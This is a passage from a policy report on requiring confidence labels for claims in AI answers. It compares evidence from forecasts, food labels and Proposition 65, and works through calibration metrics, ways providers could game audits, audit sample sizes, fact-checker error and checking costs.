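| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of readers with a link to the table opened it. If a provider explained its labels on a help page, as Google did with Bard's colours, many users probably wouldn't read the explanation. The gain from brackets is partly trivial, because readers had to state a number and the right range was in front of them. More surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside that range.

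Words may add little when numbers are given. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment with 1,202 people on NATO's probability scale, in which number ranges worked better than words alone, with or without the words beside them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote scores such as "1/10" beside its probability terms for eight years. Its analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might seem scientifically measured, but they got used to the numbers.

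Another approach is to change what the words officially mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked Americans what four IPCC terms meant to them and built two new scales from the answers. They then compared the scales with British and Australian readers' estimates. Between 41% and 50% of the estimates fell within the new scales' ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's.

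Part of this gain is automatic, because "very likely" now covers 75–100% on one scale and 65–100% on the other. Such wide ranges would be of little use in an accurate AI answer, because nearly every claim would count as "very likely".

Negative words cause extra difficulty. Wintle and colleagues found that people's estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied considerably more than those for "likely" and "very likely". *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the IPCC's wording made people think that scientists were divided or that a prediction was extreme. A label such as "30% likely to be true" may therefore be clearer than "unlikely to be true".

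### Rain forecasts

Rain forecasts are the best evidence that a public service can issue calibrated probabilities every day. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities since the 1960s. A 30% chance of rain means that any given place in the forecast area has a 30% chance of getting at least a hundredth of an inch during the stated period. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to grade weather forecasts.

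In a 1977 study, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that rain fell in Chicago about as often as the city's forecasters had predicted, at almost every level of probability. Commercial forecasts were less reliable. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones overstated the chance of rain. When the channel forecast a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver attributes this to viewers resenting unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. AI providers have a similar incentive, since users in the experiment by Warren and colleagues lost the most trust after a confident error.

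People can misunderstand a probability even when it is well calibrated. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the correct meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed made the same kind of mistake when they took a chatbot's 85% as the share of its answer that was correct. People can still use a forecast they misunderstand, because a higher number is a better reason to take an umbrella under any of these interpretations.

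Weather forecasters can achieve this calibration because they predict the same type of event every day, learn the outcome within hours, and make public forecasts that anyone can compare with public rainfall records. AI providers have far more claims to work with, but these range from birthdays to drug doses, and accuracy on one is little evidence of accuracy on the other. Most claims are already true or false when the assistant makes them, but no instrument measures this as a gauge measures rainfall, so someone has to look them up. The answers are also usually private, so outsiders can't check them. A provider could come closest to the forecasters' conditions with narrow, frequent types of claim that can be checked against a reliable database, such as dates or the prices of medicines.

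### Food labels

Food labels affect what companies sell as well as what people eat. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. The labels included nutrition panels, calorie counts on menus and symbols on the front of packets, some required by law and some voluntary.

| What the studies measured | Average change with labels | Number of results |
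|---|---|---|
| Calories consumed | −6.6% | 31 |
| Fat consumed | −10.6% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options consumed | −13.0% | 16 |
| Vegetables consumed | +13.5% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | 3 |

The largest change by far is in how much trans fat companies put in their products. This estimate rests on only three results, with a 95% confidence interval of 37.5% to 91.1%. Health campaigns and bans also pushed companies to cut trans fat in those years, so the labels may not explain the whole change. Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) reports that labels had no significant effect on the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, though few studies had looked. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, suggests that companies find it easier to change additives, such as trans fat and sodium, than ingredients that occur naturally.

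The effects on consumers are modest and may not last. The restaurant studies often covered a single meal, and many studies were not randomized. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, but a later review of 156 studies, *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, found that design mattered. Traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and warnings about particular nutrients by 3.6. If 30% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 39% would with traffic lights and 61% with warnings. This suggests that marking doubtful claims could influence readers more than putting a percentage on every claim, although food warnings identify a known quantity of salt or sugar, not a possible error.

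Like food labels, confidence labels on AI answers would reach readers just when they could affect a choice, but they would be harder to check. Every packet of the same biscuit has almost the same recipe, so one laboratory test can check the label on millions of packets. An AI answer may be unique, and the score beside each claim is the provider's own estimate, not a measured ingredient. A food company has to change the food to lower the sodium figure honestly. An AI provider could respond to embarrassing labels by making its claims more accurate, but it could also raise the scores until an auditor noticed, or leave out any claim that might score low.

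### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 is the usual example of excessive warning. Under this 1986 law, businesses must warn people before exposing them to harmful amounts of chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The law's list of chemicals had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. Polsky, a law professor who has studied the law's effects, told California's legislature that art shops, shoe manufacturers, factories and dentists filling a cavity may have to give warnings.

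Critics argue that so many warnings have little effect on what individuals do, and a search found no study measuring how consumers respond to them. There is better evidence about companies. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes interviews with people at 32 large manufacturers and retailers. Of these, 78% said that the law had prompted businesses to change their products. Among the manufacturers, 63% said that it also led them to change products sold outside California. Companies made changes mainly because they hated the idea of putting a cancer warning on a product, but also to avoid lawsuits. These are companies' own accounts, from firms that agreed to talk, so the percentages may not hold for businesses in general.

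Measurements of people's blood and urine are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) describes a study of 37 chemicals, 26 of them on the list. Payments in Proposition 65 cases partly funded the study. Levels of most of the listed chemicals fell after listing, both in California and across the country. But several unlisted chemicals declined too, so other rules and consumer campaigns probably contributed. Companies also appear to have replaced some listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. After California listed BPA, which is used in some plastics and can linings, levels of BPA fell while levels of the similar chemical BPS rose.

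The law also has drawbacks. The law firm Steptoe's *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update* argues that many of the lawsuits are really about money. A business that can't remove a chemical also has a strong reason to post a warning just in case, because it could be sued for omitting a required one.

AI providers would be similarly tempted to mark almost everything as doubtful if a law penalized them only for failing to mark false claims. A duty to use calibrated percentages would discourage this, because labels that were too low would also fail the test.

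Substitution would be harder to prevent. A provider that wanted fewer low scores could have its assistant write "Curie was a pioneer for women at the Sorbonne" instead of claiming that she was the first woman to teach there. The new sentence might count as an opinion and need no label, but the reader would learn less from it. The chemical studies detected substitution only because the researchers also measured unlisted chemicals. An auditor of AI labels would likewise need to check unlabelled sentences and look for claims that had disappeared from the answers.

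### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of laws that make companies give people information. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) trace its failures to lawmakers, companies and readers.

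Lawmakers require disclosure too often because it seems to solve a problem without banning anything or costing much public money. Companies have little reason to make the information useful and can comply with text that nobody reads. Readers may lack the time, knowledge or wish to study it. Even if each disclosure is reasonable, people meet far too many to read them all. Disclosure requirements do harm partly because of what lawmakers leave undone after adopting them. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and what kind of response would help.

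Some of this applies less to confidence labels than to the long contracts and privacy policies that people click through, because a label is a few characters long, appears beside the statement it concerns and requires no legal knowledge. The argument about quantity still applies fully, because a person who asks an assistant ten detailed questions a day could see 300 labels. Numbers are also harder for some readers than others. Wintle and colleagues found that people with better number skills interpreted the intelligence terms more accurately. A legislature that had required labels might also believe it had dealt with AI errors, although a patient could still follow a false claim about a drug dose.

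The usual argument for labels that few consumers read is that they can work anyway. If Proposition 65 leads a company to remove a toxic chemical, people who ignore the warnings benefit too. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. The evidence on food and chemicals supports one version of the argument, that companies change their products because someone can recognize the bad ones. Shoppers can see a cancer warning on one cleaning product and none on the next, and lawyers can sue over a missing warning.

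Labels on AI claims would create less of this pressure. A user who sees 60% beside a date can't tell whether another assistant would have done better, and an honest low score might make the more careful provider look worse. If the aim is to change how providers behave, a published rate of false claims for each assistant would be easier for journalists, business customers and rival companies to compare, and it would add nothing to the screen.

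## Writing a labelling rule and testing compliance

A legislature could require a confidence label on every claim, or only in fields such as medicine and law. It could also limit how far the confidence stated in labels may differ from how often the claims are true, or make providers publish audited results.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What an inspector can check | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
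| Label every claim | Extract, score and mark each claim in each answer | Whether the marks are there | Print the same number everywhere |
| Meet a calibration standard | Keep labels close to the share of claims that are true | A sample of labelled claims against the facts | Print the average, or add easy claims |
| Publish audited results by subject | Pay for an independent test of each version and publish it | The auditor's questions, verdicts and sums, and a repeat of part of the test | Group subjects to hide weak ones, or submit a better version than users get |
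| Label only set fields | Recognize questions in those fields and label the answers | Labels in those fields, against professional sources | Treat a medical question as general conversation |

A rule that requires a label on every claim is the easiest to inspect. An inspector can ask the AI a hundred questions and look for unlabelled claims without knowing whether any of them is true. The provider and the inspector would still disagree about which sentences contain a claim, as trained annotators do, and the rule would not require the confidence numbers to be accurate. A calibration standard would require claims labelled 80% to be true about 80% of the time, but inspectors could enforce it only by fact-checking the claims.

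Publishing audited results does not require on-screen labels. It could also start soon, because measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already supply both. However, benchmark questions differ from what people ask in private, and a provider could hide poor results on drug doses in a broad category such as "health". An inspector who suspected that the tested version was better than the public one could buy an ordinary subscription and repeat some of the questions.

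A labelling duty limited to set fields, such as medicine and law, covers the claims that can do most harm, and testers can check many of them quickly in drug references and case databases. But it can be hard to decide which answers fall within a field. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" is plainly a medical question, and a week of menus for someone with kidney disease also contains medical claims. Providers might treat requests for such menus as non-medical or decline them.

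According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a different kind of rule for court filings in September 2026. A human would have to review any filing prepared with generative AI and verify its authorities, quotations and citations. The person who files would be responsible for this check and would not have to give probabilities.

### Why calibration alone is a poor standard

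A provider can print its average accuracy beside every claim and have no calibration error, as in the earlier example of 70%. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and its scores can separate 500 that are 99% likely to be true from 500 that are 81% likely. Labelling the two halves 99% and 81% is just as well calibrated as labelling every claim 90%, but 95 of the 100 false claims are in the 81% half, so a reader who checks only that half can catch nearly all the errors.

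| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every claim | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 99% on half, 81% on half | 0 | 0.082 | 0.75 |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way of splitting the Brier score that explains the difference:

Brier = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a)

Reliability, the only term a calibration limit restricts, is the average squared gap between each label and the share of claims with that label that are true. It is zero in both rows. The last term depends only on a, the share of all claims that are true, and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy of the claims under each label and the overall accuracy. It is zero for the single label and 0.09² = 0.0081 for the two labels, because the accuracy of each half is nine points from 90%.

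A limit on the Brier score would be better, but it couldn't be a fixed number. A provider whose claims are 99% true could label them all 99% and score 0.0099, far below the score of the useful labels in the table. It would be fairer to compare each provider's score with that of the best single label for the same claims. The two-label system improves on that score by 9%, while using a single label gives no improvement. An auditor would need about 320 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% improvement.

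Providers may have reasons to publish labels that are less precise than they could be. A company that found its claims about drugs were 81% reliable and its claims about geography 99% reliable might prefer to print 90% on both. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who has to pass a calibration test but gains from influencing the audience. In its example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so an honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster can instead announce 60% after some days of each kind and 40% after the rest, mixed so that it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. These vaguer forecasts also pass the test. In the long run, the test allows any blurring of the honest forecasts in which each announced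 probability matches how often it rains. The paper also describes a financial platform that gains from blurring because precise forecasts reduce the time users spend on it.

According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The forecaster has to see the outcomes of earlier forecasts while making later ones, so the result is most relevant to a provider that keeps getting verdicts from its auditor.

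A provider with a poor record could also manipulate the expected calibration error. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that a forecaster can lower this error by basing forecasts on past results instead of honest beliefs. If only 85% of the claims labelled 90% have been true so far, the provider can raise that share by putting the 90% label on claims it is nearly certain of. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure on which such misreporting never helps. But any calibrated labels still get an error close to zero on that measure, including a 90% label on every claim if 90% of the claims are true.

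A confidence label can be accurate on average and still hide predictable errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that gives every answer a score of 0.8. The score is calibrated because 80% of the answers are right, but all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Recalibrating the score could not reveal this pattern. The paper's audit method tests whether errors are associated with features of the question or answer, such as units of time. It finds patterns only in the features the auditor chose to include, so a labelling rule would have to name some in advance.

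### Evasions that change the answer

The provider writes the answers as well as the labels, so it can lower its measured calibration error by adding easy claims. Suppose an answer has 20 claims labelled 95%, but only 17 of them (85%) are true. The calibration error is 0.10. If the assistant adds 20 obvious claims, such as "Warsaw is a city", and labels them 99%, the error falls to 0.055, although the original claims are no more reliable than before.

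*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of padding affects accuracy scores such as FActScore. Models trained to produce obvious or repetitive claims scored above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. To prevent this, *CORE* filters claims before fact-checking them. When one claim implies another, the filter keeps only one. It also gives little weight to anything that follows from facts true of everyone in the category, such as "this person exists". An auditor could apply the same filter to labelled claims.

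Vague wording is harder to police because it is sometimes appropriate. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built software that keeps a claim, makes it less specific or drops it, depending on the evidence. On 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4, the share supported by evidence rose from 92.3% to 98.7%. The published totals imply that the software dropped about 620 claims and made about 260 less specific, so changing about 8% of the claims removed roughly five-sixths of the unsupported ones. Readers benefit if the removed details were doubtful, but a provider could also use the method to pass a test without improving its model. An auditor can measure how much detail is lost by asking for specific facts, such as the year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and counting how many answers supply them.

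A provider that chose how to divide its answers into claims could hide errors, as the finest division of the faulty Curie sentence did. The auditor therefore needs its own program for extracting claims and must use it on every provider's answers. The auditor could give each claim the lowest label that the provider put on any of the claim's words. Providers could also avoid having errors counted by writing ambiguously if the auditor's program discards unclear sentences, as Metropolitansky and Larson's does, so an audit should count the discarded sentences.

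Providers could also train on the test or recognize it. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private to prevent the former. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal to answer as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have raised the scores of models that declined the hardest questions. A refusal in ordinary conversation has no such natural score, so an auditor would have to publish the share of questions declined. The auditor must also be prevented from repeating a test until it comes out well. *GauntletScore* did this by freezing its software before the test, running every claim exactly once and releasing the individual results.

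### How many claims an audit needs

To test whether claims labelled 95% are true 95% of the time, an auditor checks a sample of n claims. For a margin of error d,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share of true claims and 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence level. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.02, n is about 456.

That figure assumes independent claims, but errors within an answer tend to come together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get half a biography wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that analysts who ignore such clusters can badly misjudge the precision of their results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

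1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per answer in the sample and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the auditor needs about 1,320 claims. The 0.1 is an assumption, and an auditor would have to estimate the correlation from real answers.

Taking fewer claims from each answer reduces the total:

| Claims checked per answer | Claims needed | Answers needed |
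|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,320 | 66 |
| 5 | 640 | 128 |
| 1 | 456 | 456 |

Generating another answer takes almost no effort compared with checking a claim, so an auditor should check one or two claims from each of many answers. Each answer must be to a different question. Dey and colleagues treat the question as the unit of sampling because several answers to one question often share the same mistake.

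Testing a lower label requires a larger sample. For a 70% label and the same two-point margin, the auditor needs about 2,020 independent claims, or 5,850 if each answer contributes 20. A five-point margin reduces these to about 320 and 940.

Testers have to repeat the test for each combination of subject, language and model version, because good calibration in one is weak evidence of good calibration in another. Ten subjects, five languages and three versions a year make 150 combinations. At 1,320 claims each, that is 198,000 claims a year for the 95% label alone.

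Some claims in the sample will have no verdict. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. They found support for 929 and evidence against 250. The web pages they had didn't settle another 559, and the remaining 175 weren't statements that can be true or false. Of the claims they could decide, 79% were true. The share would be 53% if every undecided claim counted as false, and 86% if every one counted as true. Ordinary questions probably leave fewer claims undecided, but even 5% would matter in a test with a two-point margin. Leaving undecided claims out of the test would also reward a provider for making claims that nobody can check.

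A rule must also specify when a claim has to be true and who decides whether it is. Answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues tied each verdict to a date. They accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, listed companies and newspapers. A regulator would need a similar list for every country, and people would dispute its choice of sources on political subjects.

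### When the fact-checker is wrong

Suppose the labels are perfect, and 3% of the fact-checker's verdicts are wrong in either direction. Of the claims labelled 95%, the checker will count as true

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923

The provider appears to be 2.7 points overconfident, so it fails a test that allows only two. Wrong verdicts don't cancel out, because there are 19 true claims to misjudge for every false one. If 10% of verdicts were wrong, the same labels would appear to be 86% accurate.

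If the auditor knows the error rates, it can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share that the checker counted as true, q₁ is the share of true claims it judges correctly and q₀ the share of false ones. In the example, (0.923 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.97 − 1) gives 0.95 again. But the correction is only as good as the error rates. An auditor who believed the checker was wrong 5% of the time would get 0.97. Measuring a 3% error rate to within one point takes about 1,100 claims whose truth is already known, although the auditor can reuse them while the checker and the type of claim stay the same. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so the sample of 456 independent claims grows to about 770.

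An error rate of 3% is optimistic even for people. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the Japanese claims, all three sets of verdicts agreed on 94%, but the annotators already had the passage that settled each claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 88% of 49 claims from AI search tools. If they made errors independently and equally often, each was wrong about 6.5% of the time. At that rate, claims accurately labelled 95% would appear to be right only 89% of the time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators agreed on 78% to 84% of labels, depending on what they were judging.

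Specialized claims are much harder to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, most of them planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from a series of AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly. In the first round, specialists switched from a wrong verdict to the AI's correct one on 22% of the test claims, and from a correct verdict to the AI's wrong one on 3%.

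AI checkers make too many errors to be used alone in an audit. The best one in *DeepFact* judged 87% of the claims correctly. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the text of the web page that settled each claim, and the models chose the right verdict out of three for 65% to 75% of claims. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on claims that directly answered the question (67%) than on supplementary ones (77%). *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports that an automatic score for scientific claims matched annotators with a degree in the field only 69% of the time.

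The errors also tend to be true claims marked as unsupported or false. Where both annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore marked as supported but only 65% of those marked as unsupported. Meyer and colleagues observe that a true claim marked false looks like overconfidence. When they corrected the grading of their trivia questions, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

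This suggests a remedy that takes little work: have people recheck every claim that the software marks as false. In the 1,320-claim audit with a 3% error rate, they would recheck about 102 claims, of which 38 are actually true. If the recheck is accurate, the measured share of true claims rises from 92.3% to about 95.2%.

The auditor also has to recheck a random sample of the claims marked true, because some checkers miss most errors. A checker that caught only a fifth of them would make 95% accuracy look like 99%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes an AI judge that reported no errors in a batch. In that case the correction formula gives no limit on the true error rate, and only independent human checks can supply one. Letting the provider appeal against verdicts wouldn't reveal the missed errors either, since a provider would never contest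 a mistake in its favour.

### What a check costs

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. The research reports in *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At the other extreme, annotators for *MUCH* (2025) got through roughly 350 claims an hour in a simpler task, and software labelled the whole dataset for about $50. The table applies these costs to one audit of 1,320 claims:

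| Method | Cost per claim | Cost of 1,320 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three professional annotators, web evidence | $7.50 | $9,900 |
| AI agent that searches and reads research, 83% accurate | $1.16 | $1,530 |
| The same agent checking ten claims together, 76% accurate | $0.21 | $280 |
| AI model given selected passages | about $0.0015 | $2 |

At $7.50 a claim, the 198,000 checks in the earlier example would cost about $1.5 million a year. A large AI company could easily pay that, but a start-up with the same number of subjects and languages would have to pay the same amount.

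Cost also limits what a provider can do before it shows an answer. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost on average. A rule that in effect required a search for every claim would therefore raise the cost of a cheap answer more than a hundredfold.

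### Technical standards

A search found no technical standard for claim-level confidence labels. The closest material is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and covers how to test AI models in general.

The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the sources of variation in test results and estimate how hard each question is. An auditor could use these methods to compare providers that answered different questions. The type of model it uses can also estimate results for a small group of questions, such as medical questions in Portuguese, partly from results for similar groups. If the groups really are similar, the small group might not need a full sample of its own.

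A second NIST document, still a draft in March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it covers choosing the test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also run a pilot evaluation programme called ARIA and, according to its report on the pilot, is still developing how it handles measurement uncertainty, among other things.

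An auditor could build a procedure from these parts. A regulator would still have to decide how much error to accept, which sources to permit, which extraction program to use and how to treat undecided claims, and each of those choices could change who passes.

### What the rule would cover

Most answers appear in private chats, which an auditor shouldn't be free to read. The auditor can send its own questions, but these will miss much of what happens in real use, including long chat histories and questions with false premises. The provider could instead draw a random sample of real answers and pass on only the extracted claims, without names. This works for public facts such as Marie Curie's dates, but a claim about a user's own illness may identify the user, and nobody outside the chat could check it.

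A voice assistant could say only serious doubts aloud ("I'm less sure about the year") and put the full labels in a written transcript. Listeners would then probably take everything else as certain, so the rule would have to set the level of doubt at which the assistant must say so.

An AI agent may act on a claim without showing it to the user. If it reorders a prescription at the wrong dose, it has relied on a false claim, but the user sees only the pharmacy's receipt. Sánchez proposes a record that links each claim to the document supporting it, which an outsider can check without access to the model. A rule for agents could require such records, and could also require the agent to ask the user before doing something irreversible based on a claim with a low confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that looking something up, declining or asking for clarification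 at such a point can prevent errors that a confidence score alone can't.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer doesn't control what users see. The duty to label answers would have to fall on whoever offers the model to the public as a service, and there would be no provider to regulate when someone runs the model at home. The developer could publish calibration results and scoring software with the model, but the results may stop being valid once someone trains it further.

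Small providers often build on a large company's model and could share its audit. But they add their own instructions, search tools and settings, which can change the claims and the scores, so a shared audit would only partly cover their products. Exempting services below a certain number of users would spare them the cost, but the exemption would include a small medical chatbot whose errors could be more dangerous than those of a general assistant.

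Labels shown as colours or pop-up boxes are usually lost when people copy an answer into an email or a school essay, but percentages written into the text are kept. A rule could require the "copy" button to include the labels and the date of the answer, since some of the facts will change. Users could still delete the labels, and many would, because an essay full of percentages would show that the text came from an AI.
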